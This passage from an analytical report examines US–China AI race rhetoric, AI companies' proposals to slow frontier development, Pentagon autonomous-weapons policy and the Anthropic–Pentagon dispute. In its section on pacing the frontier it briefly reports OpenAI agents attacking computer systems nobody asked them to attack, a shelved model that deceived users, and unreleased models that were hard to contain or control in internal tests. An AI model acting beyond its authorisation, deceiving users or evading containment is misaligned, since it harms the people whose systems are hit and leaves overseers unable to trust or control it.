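The clearest example is Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop selling to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars", when the company's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. The figure is the company's own, and the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models. Even so, a company that used China only as a talking point would probably have kept the customers. OpenAI had blocked developers in China from using its models in 2024, but Chhabra told senators that no other leading AI company had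 extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

Anthropic has also annoyed Nvidia, a supplier that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Amodei has consistently supported chip controls. In 2025, he and the former White House official Matt Pottinger argued for them in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. The same year, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked him how he could support controls after warning for years about a race. He said the two positions weren't really opposed, because he worried most about a race between equally matched countries. Anthropic's 2026 paper makes the same argument. But the controls would have benefited Anthropic throughout, so this consistency is weaker evidence than the lost customers.

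OpenAI has been less consistent about regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful models. The same month, he and two colleagues suggested in an OpenAI post that companies might agree to limit how fast AI improved each year. Two years later he called mandatory approval disastrous, and OpenAI asked for protection from state rules. He may have changed his mind as Chinese models improved. But the change also followed the election of a US government that disliked regulation, and OpenAI's interests explain it just as well.

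Huang and Zuckerberg have taken few positions on China that obviously hurt their companies. Liang (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI* that Huang opposed such a ban in July 2026, but Nvidia benefits from free models because people need chips to run them. This doesn't make Huang insincere, but when his beliefs match Nvidia's interests, outsiders can't tell which he would put first if they conflicted.

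### What have executives said in private?

According to a New Yorker investigation that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish its national AI plan that year, but no public evidence of the project Altman described has appeared. Although the conversation was private, Altman was asking for money, so his warning is poor evidence of what he believed.

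The emails made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are better evidence, because the founders were writing to one another. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The rival in these messages was an American company, so the founders' wish to build AGI first did not begin with a fear of China. But lawyers chose which emails to publish, and the founders could have come to fear China later, since Chinese AI was much weaker at the time.

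Meta's public warnings about China also seem inconsistent with one account of its private conduct. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to the Senate in April 2025 that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies from 2015, while it was trying to enter the Chinese market. Meta said her testimony was false. If she was right, the briefings began three years before Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition.

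Anthropic's leaders have also been more flexible in private. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he was "not thrilled about it" but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The memo doesn't contradict his view of China, but it shows that he was willing to compromise on authoritarian governments when his company needed capital to keep up with its competitors.

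These documents suggest that rivalry among American companies and the need for money shaped the companies' plans at least as much as competition with China did. None of the documents shows an executive privately dismissing China as a competitor.

### Do their offers to slow down cost them anything?

In autumn 2026, companies that had cited China as a reason to move fast began to propose limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

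On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only as their safeguards improve. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring such a limit by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A lower score means better prediction, so companies could agree not to go below a certain score.

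Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using perplexity as the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text.

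The companies have also taken steps that didn't depend on an agreement.

| Step | What the company gave up | Why the cost may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposed shared limits | Nothing yet | The limits would apply only if other companies accepted them |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Several weeks of sales of a new leading model | The model did badly in alignment tests and might have driven customers away, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November |
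| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over competitors | It could use the time for other research |
| Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model to improve future models for the first 14 days | Two weeks of the model's help with research | Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days |

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's most expensive decision, because Anthropic was ahead and customers could easily switch. Reuters reported in September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards. A cynical company might also have held back a model that deceived users, but would have been tempted to release it and fix the problems later.

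Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as publicity, because it gave competitors time to catch up. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than any loss.

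The 14-day wait is a much weaker signal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, notes that if six more generations of models were enough to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A joint slowdown may benefit the leader by making it harder for competitors to catch up. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to the call, so protecting Anthropic's position can't be the whole explanation.

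### How China limits the offers

Amodei still gives China as a reason not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. His September essay says that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But China is only about six to nine months behind, so Chinese companies could overtake American ones if only the American companies slowed down by a year.

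Tighter chip controls are meant to solve this problem. If they extended the American lead to 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes in its policy paper, companies could use some of that time for safety work. The plan is coherent, but it depends on a lead that controls haven't yet produced. It also has American companies slow down only after China has been weakened, which Beijing would find hard to see as restraint.

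Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from America's short lead. He thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, longer than any realistic American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, which nobody knows.

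OpenAI's proposal is harder to reconcile with its earlier argument about China. In 2025 Lehane told the White House that even state safety rules could give China an advantage. A cap on model capabilities could slow American companies far more than those rules would. Altman and Brockman say every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, but unless Chinese companies make it too, OpenAI's 2025 argument would count against the proposal.

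### What the unreleased models hide

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release the models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

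The employees' fears may be sincere, but stories about models too powerful to release can also impress investors. Neither company revealed much in its response. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back.

If the report is right, public comparisons with Chinese models may understate the American lead, although Chinese companies could also have unreleased models. Outsiders have misjudged even released models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that public estimates had typically been too high, which would have led any analyst in Beijing who relied on them to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic needed.

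A company can also hold back a release without slowing its research. It loses revenue by keeping its best model from customers, but its own researchers can still use the model to build a better one. Apart from Anthropic's two-week wait, neither company has announced a limit on this internal use.

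## Do military programmes match the promise to keep humans in charge?

On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in major military decisions. Ten days later, two Pentagon officials sent out deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

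The new command wouldn't necessarily break the pledge to keep humans in charge. A drone has no pilot on board, but someone on the ground may still choose each target and decide when to fire. American and Chinese plans fit the pledge if people make those choices, but there is much less public evidence about that than about how many drones each country buys.

### What American rules allow

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

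American diplomats told the United Nations weapons talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible word, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. Judgment is also less than control, so a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon can satisfy the directive even if the weapon later picks its own target. An explanation of the 2023 version, quoted by Breaking Defense, likewise said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

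Under a Pentagon directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles arriving too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the directive affects, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

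The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. No new version seems to have become public by early December, although the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes. Worried about the hurry, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would stop autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in systems fielded too quickly.

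The memorandum accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It defines 11 terms, including "controllability", but doesn't define human oversight.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. One of its projects would use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The requirement for human judgment still stands, but the strategy gives officials a reason to interpret it loosely.

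### What the Pentagon is buying

| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023–25 | About $1 billion over two years | Thousands of inexpensive drones, though it delivered fewer than planned by its deadline |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $8.9 billion planned for 2025–29 | Jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters |
| Drone Dominance | About $1 billion | Hundreds of thousands of small attack drones |
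| Maven Smart System | Contract worth up to about $1.3 billion | Software that combines intelligence and suggests targets |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225 million at first, then a request for about $54 billion for 2027 | Drones and autonomy for all the armed services |

The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, is 240 times the group's original budget. Congress may approve much less, but the Pentagon clearly wants very large numbers of unmanned weapons. The budget doesn't show how many of them will choose their own targets.

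Keeping humans in control of large numbers of drones takes many people, though. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission needs three to six people for each small drone. An army that wanted 10,000 such drones in the air at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people to operate them. Most drones also depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Both problems give armed forces a reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone, whatever their leaders have promised.

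Software can reduce the human role without any change to the drone. In 2024 researchers at CSET described an American army corps that used Maven to select targets with about 20 people, work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped eventually to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have:

3,600 seconds ÷ (1,000 ÷ 20) = 72 seconds per decision

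That may be enough time to check a tank in an open field, but it's very little for a building in a city. A human would still have made every decision, so the system would comply with even the strictest version of Bessent's pledge.

CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right, because the choice of target increasingly happens in the software. Under the current definition, software that only recommends targets to an operator could escape the reviews that an autonomous drone would face.

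### Why did the Pentagon fall out with Anthropic?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human supervision.

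Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said its competitors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. When Anthropic still refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that let the government exclude it from defence contracts.

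Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said that a contractor's openly declared limits were not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

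Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was already switching rapidly to other companies' models. NSPM-11 also directed agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. One of those policies is to prevent suppliers from blocking the use of military AI.

The evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted Claude to run fully autonomous weapons. During the dispute its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop AI weapons that operated without human involvement. Hegseth said he objected to letting a supplier set the rules, and a government could hold that view while intending to keep humans in charge. The California court thought the sanctions were mainly meant to make an example of a critic.

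Still, the Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities" rather than sign a limit on autonomous warfare. OpenAI accepted a weaker limit in the agreement it made with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. According to the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon could not use its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where human control was required by law, regulation or Pentagon policy, the last of which the Pentagon can rewrite. Bessent's pledge is also weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted, since two of his three versions cover only major operations.

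### How China would define a banned weapon

In April 2018, at the UN weapons talks in Geneva, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not support a ban on developing them. Its position paper listed five characteristics of such weapons:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point during the task.
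- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five of the definition's features. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets would fall outside the definition if it had a recall button or attacked only tanks. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, noted that China's air force announced a contest for autonomous drone swarms at about the time its diplomats endorsed the ban. The contest was compatible with the ban because the definition was so narrow.

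In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as humans could always suspend them. The proposal was clearer than the 2018 paper, and would allow most of what the United States is developing too.

### What the Chinese military writes and buys

China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI shapes both weapons and command, was approaching. Officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have written about it at length. Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for humans to follow. Other PLA writers want people to plan operations and machines to carry them out.

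Chinese journal articles on military AI are closer to essays from an American war college than to orders, and many are cautious. A 2024 CSET study of 59 of them found that experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. The Party's insistence on controlling the army could make it either more or less willing to hand decisions to machines. Leaders who distrust junior officers may not want to trust machines, but they may also like the idea of weapons that can't disobey.

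Purchases are better evidence. In its 2021 study, CSET found 343 AI contracts from April to November 2020, about a third of them for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mainly aircraft and submarines. The researchers noted that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, but that military-linked laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use.

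CSET later studied much larger samples. One study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 found that the suppliers included many universities and newer private companies as well as the traditional state arms makers. Another, of more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same years, found that the PLA was seeking drone swarms and software to help commanders decide faster. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders had begun to mention DeepSeek's models.

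The PLA is looking for much the same things as the Pentagon. But a procurement request for a "swarm" seldom reveals whether an operator must approve each attack, and the most sensitive purchases are secret. China also publishes no budget for autonomous weapons to compare with the American one.

### How both countries voted

Governments have had several chances to publicly endorse human responsibility for military AI. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produce declarations that aren't legally binding, and the UN General Assembly votes on resolutions that mostly call for further talks on autonomous weapons.

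| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to four and the 2025 one by 164 to six, so both countries had become outliers. But only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration there.

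The United States changed its vote after a change of president, but Directive 3000.09 had the same wording in December 2025 as in December 2023, when the country voted yes. The votes are therefore better evidence of each administration's attitude to international rules than of what its weapons would do. China's voting record is harder to reconcile with its diplomacy, because it calls for UN governance of AI but has abstained from General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats prefer the Geneva talks, where decisions need consensus, so China can block any text it dislikes.

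### Why would a breach be so hard to see?

The table applies three standards to hypothetical weapons. It uses Bessent's third version of the pledge, under which no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

| System | Bessent's pledge | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2018 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself while a sailor watches | Allowed | Allowed, usually without senior review | Not covered |
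| Software that suggests 1,000 targets an hour for officers to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Swarm that picks targets in an area chosen by an officer, who can recall it | Allowed, if choosing the area counts as involvement | Allowed after review or a waiver | Not covered |
| Weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks anything it finds | Possibly allowed, if a human launched it | Very unlikely to pass review | Use banned if it also learns beyond human expectations |

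Both countries could build and use the swarm without clearly violating any of the three. An officer might approve its mission at dawn, and the 500 drones could then select human targets all day. Either government could say that a human had been involved in the decision, because "decision" might mean the order to begin the operation or the choice to kill a particular person. "Major" is just as unclear, because nobody has said whether a thousand small attacks, which could do more damage than one large one, would count together.

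Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Even specialists use the term loosely. For example, CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Even with better definitions, an outsider would struggle to detect a violation. An outsider can count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but human involvement depends on training, orders and software settings, which the photographs don't show. A software update can let a drone attack without the operator approval it used to require, and the drone will look the same. A designer could also keep the approval screen but have the attack go ahead unless the operator objects within ten seconds.

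The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model, Claude, and no technical means of enforcing its limits on that use. If a model's supplier can't tell whether its customer is keeping a promise, a foreign government is much less likely to be able to.

Observers might learn more from a war. If drones kept finding new targets while heavy jamming cut their links, observers could infer that no human was approving each attack. But that evidence would come only after the kind of attacks the promise was meant to prevent, and the country using the drones could still say that an officer had set the limits in advance.

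### Nuclear weapons are a different case

Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is easier to believe, because neither country would gain from a launch that no person ordered. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, that decision belongs to the top Party leaders, who have guarded it closely and would probably not want to delegate any of it to a machine.

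Self-interest doesn't guarantee that leaders will keep humans in charge. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation. Even that system apparently left the final step to officers in a bunker. AI could also influence a nuclear decision without making it. A leader with ten minutes to judge a warning might formally be in control but have no way to question the software that produced it.

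States have more incentive to give up human control of conventional weapons than of nuclear ones. A side whose drones can still attack when jamming cuts them off from their operators may win a battle that a more cautious side would lose, and a mistaken strike on a truck does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. Keeping the nuclear promise is therefore weak evidence that either state will keep a promise about drones.

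### Is a vague promise better than none?

There is a reasonable case for the vague wording. The right human role varies because a sailor under missile attack has seconds to decide, while a general planning an air campaign has weeks. A precise definition could go out of date quickly, or lawyers could write it to exclude everything their own side was building, as China's 2018 definition nearly does. Two governments that distrust each other might also need to agree on a principle before they can discuss details. Officers and lawyers in both countries could then cite their own leader's words when objecting to a particular weapon.

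Loose commitments have sometimes become firmer. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty turned this into a legal obligation four years later. But the United States and the Soviet Union had little military use for orbiting bombs, whereas the United States and China both plan to rely on drones. A vague pledge could also make things worse if it lets leaders claim to have dealt with the problem, or if the two sides interpret it differently and each comes to believe the other is cheating.

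The pledge would be more useful if officials defined even one of its terms. They could start with "involved", for instance by agreeing that a person must actively approve an attack and that failing to object doesn't count. Compliance would still be hard to check, but the definition would rule out some weapons that both countries could now build while claiming to have kept their word.

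## Can talk of a race bring the race about?

Governments that can't check each other's promises have to guess at each other's aims, and talk of a race may lead them to guess wrong. The China specialist Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US published its AI Action Plan. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, according to Transformer. If so, a claim written largely for Americans weakened the people in China who most favoured caution.

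### Two ways to misjudge a rival

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict. AI makes the dilemma worse because defensive and offensive work look alike. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's systems.

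In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two models of such rivalries. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. Firmness stops it and concessions encourage it, as Britain's concessions to Hitler in 1938 are usually said to have done. In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. Firmness frightens it into arming, which the first state then takes as proof that the rival was hostile all along. Many accounts of the years before 1914 follow this pattern.

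The two models recommend opposite policies, and the right choice depends on what the rival wants. A government that wrongly chooses firmness may never discover its mistake, because a rival builds weapons whether it is frightened or aggressive.

A simple game shows when talk can make a difference. Suppose the United States and China can each slow their work on superintelligence or race to build it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for either country, with higher numbers being better.

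| This country | The other country | Payoff in a stag hunt | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

Only the value of winning alone differs between the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Here, each country wants to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. If p is the probability that the other country slows, slowing is the better choice when:

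4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A government that put this probability at 75 percent would slow down. It would race if a belligerent speech reduced its estimate to 60 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speech would change nothing, because the government would be racing already.

Talk can also change the game that leaders think they are playing. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he claims that winning alone is worth a great deal. A government that believed him might raise its estimate of that payoff from 3 to 5, and would then race even if it trusted the other side completely.

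The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes something close to the prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more, so both must race. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips is hard to reconcile with this. Winning may also be worth less than the article assumes. Rendall and colleagues stress that the winner could lose control of a superintelligence, and they cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Nobody knows the true payoffs, so leaders will act on their beliefs about them.

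### How a false claim could come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They warned of developers cutting corners on safety and of a greater risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant regards remains one (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West.

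The argument that such a story could fulfil itself has four steps:

1. Americans claim that China is racing to dominate the world through AI, which goes beyond the evidence.
2. Chinese leaders hear this and conclude that the United States is seeking dominance itself.
3. They respond by speeding up their own work.
4. Americans take the response as proof that the claim was right.

Some American statements could alarm Beijing. In a 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991". He meant a world where democracies kept the upper hand, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official could read the phrase as a wish for the end of Communist Party rule. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western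 AI domination seriously.

Rendall and colleagues also fear that such talk could provoke China, and they describe three dangers of a race. The United States could lose. The race could start a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side might overestimate its chances. Humans could also lose control of superintelligence, because developers in a hurry would have less time to make it safe. These dangers are a reason to test the argument, but they are not evidence that talk would cause the race.

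### Have the two governments reacted to each other's words?

The first step holds only for the strongest claims. The Chinese government doesn't seem to be trying to build superintelligence first, but several Chinese companies want AGI, and both governments are competing for customers and influence.

The clearest reaction to a rival's words came from Washington, where China's 2017 AI plan, with its goals for 2030, caused alarm almost at once. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference there that China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025 and would dominate the industry by 2030. He added that the Chinese government had said so itself. In fact the plan's goal for 2025 was to lead the world in some technologies and applications.

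Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on AI, which told Congress in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making tools. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls had worked for the commission. An exaggerated reading of China's plan helped persuade Americans that they were in a race, though the real progress Chinese companies had made in the meantime also contributed.

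The plan was partly a reaction to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI compared the effect of the win to that of Sputnik, the New York Times reported.

Beijing has also reacted most strongly to American actions rather than statements. In March 2023, five months after the first American chip controls, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. That May China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and in the summer it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In 2024 it created a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as its two predecessors combined. Beijing had been subsidising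 chips since well before the controls, so the controls don't fully explain the fund. An independent chip industry would also be useful to China whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

Words can still affect how a rival interprets an action. Three weeks before the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. Anyone in Beijing who had read this had good reason to doubt that the controls were aimed only at China's military.

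There is little evidence that American words alone changed Chinese policy. The best example is Howard Lutnick's remark about "addicted" Chinese developers, which reportedly helped turn Chinese leaders against Nvidia's H20 chip. The remark made them less willing to accept computing power, the opposite of what the self-fulfilling argument predicts.

There is little public evidence of how Chinese leaders read the 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI. Whether or not it frightened them, they have not visibly copied it. Transformer found no concerted government effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state project would need. Chinese leaders may have noticed that Congress didn't adopt the proposal. They may also see less at stake, since China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government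 that sees AI this way has little reason to panic if a rival gets a few months ahead.

But Chinese officials could change their minds. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that such deep disagreement about what superintelligence could do is destabilising. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed greatly about how destructive the weapons were.

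Xiao argues that talk of a race also encourages officials to see even defensive measures as hostile, and that they could then mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. She gives no example, but the risk is plausible because officials might have very little time to find out what had happened.

Sometimes a supposed reaction to a rival is only a justification for a decision already made. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order, and he did so on the day R1 appeared, so the model can't have been the reason.

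Race talk has also made cooperation harder to defend in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. But Bessent was soon helping to arrange an AI dialogue with Beijing, so even people who use this rhetoric can still negotiate.

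So talk of a race can lead to action, as the self-fulfilling argument claims, but less directly than in its four steps. The talk seems to mainly influence the speaker's own side, where it helps win support for budgets and export controls. The rival then responds to those policies.

### Earlier races that began with a mistake

The United States built an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). Germany never came close to building one. Some physicists on the American project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they remained uneasy until the first test, even though calculations made this look very unlikely. By then Germany had surrendered, so the race that had justified the project was over. The fear of a German bomb had come from what physicists knew about German science and didn't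 depend on boasts by German leaders.

The missile gap is a closer match because it involved a false public claim. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles helped convince Americans that they were behind, and the United States then built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, so the gap Americans had wrongly feared ten years earlier had become real.

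That looks like a spiral, though Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary in 1979, thought American restraint had made no difference. "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build," he said that year.

### Would it help to know how far ahead the other side is?

McNamara's remark suggests that rivals would race less if they knew more about each other. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which that knowledge usually makes them take greater risks.

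Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

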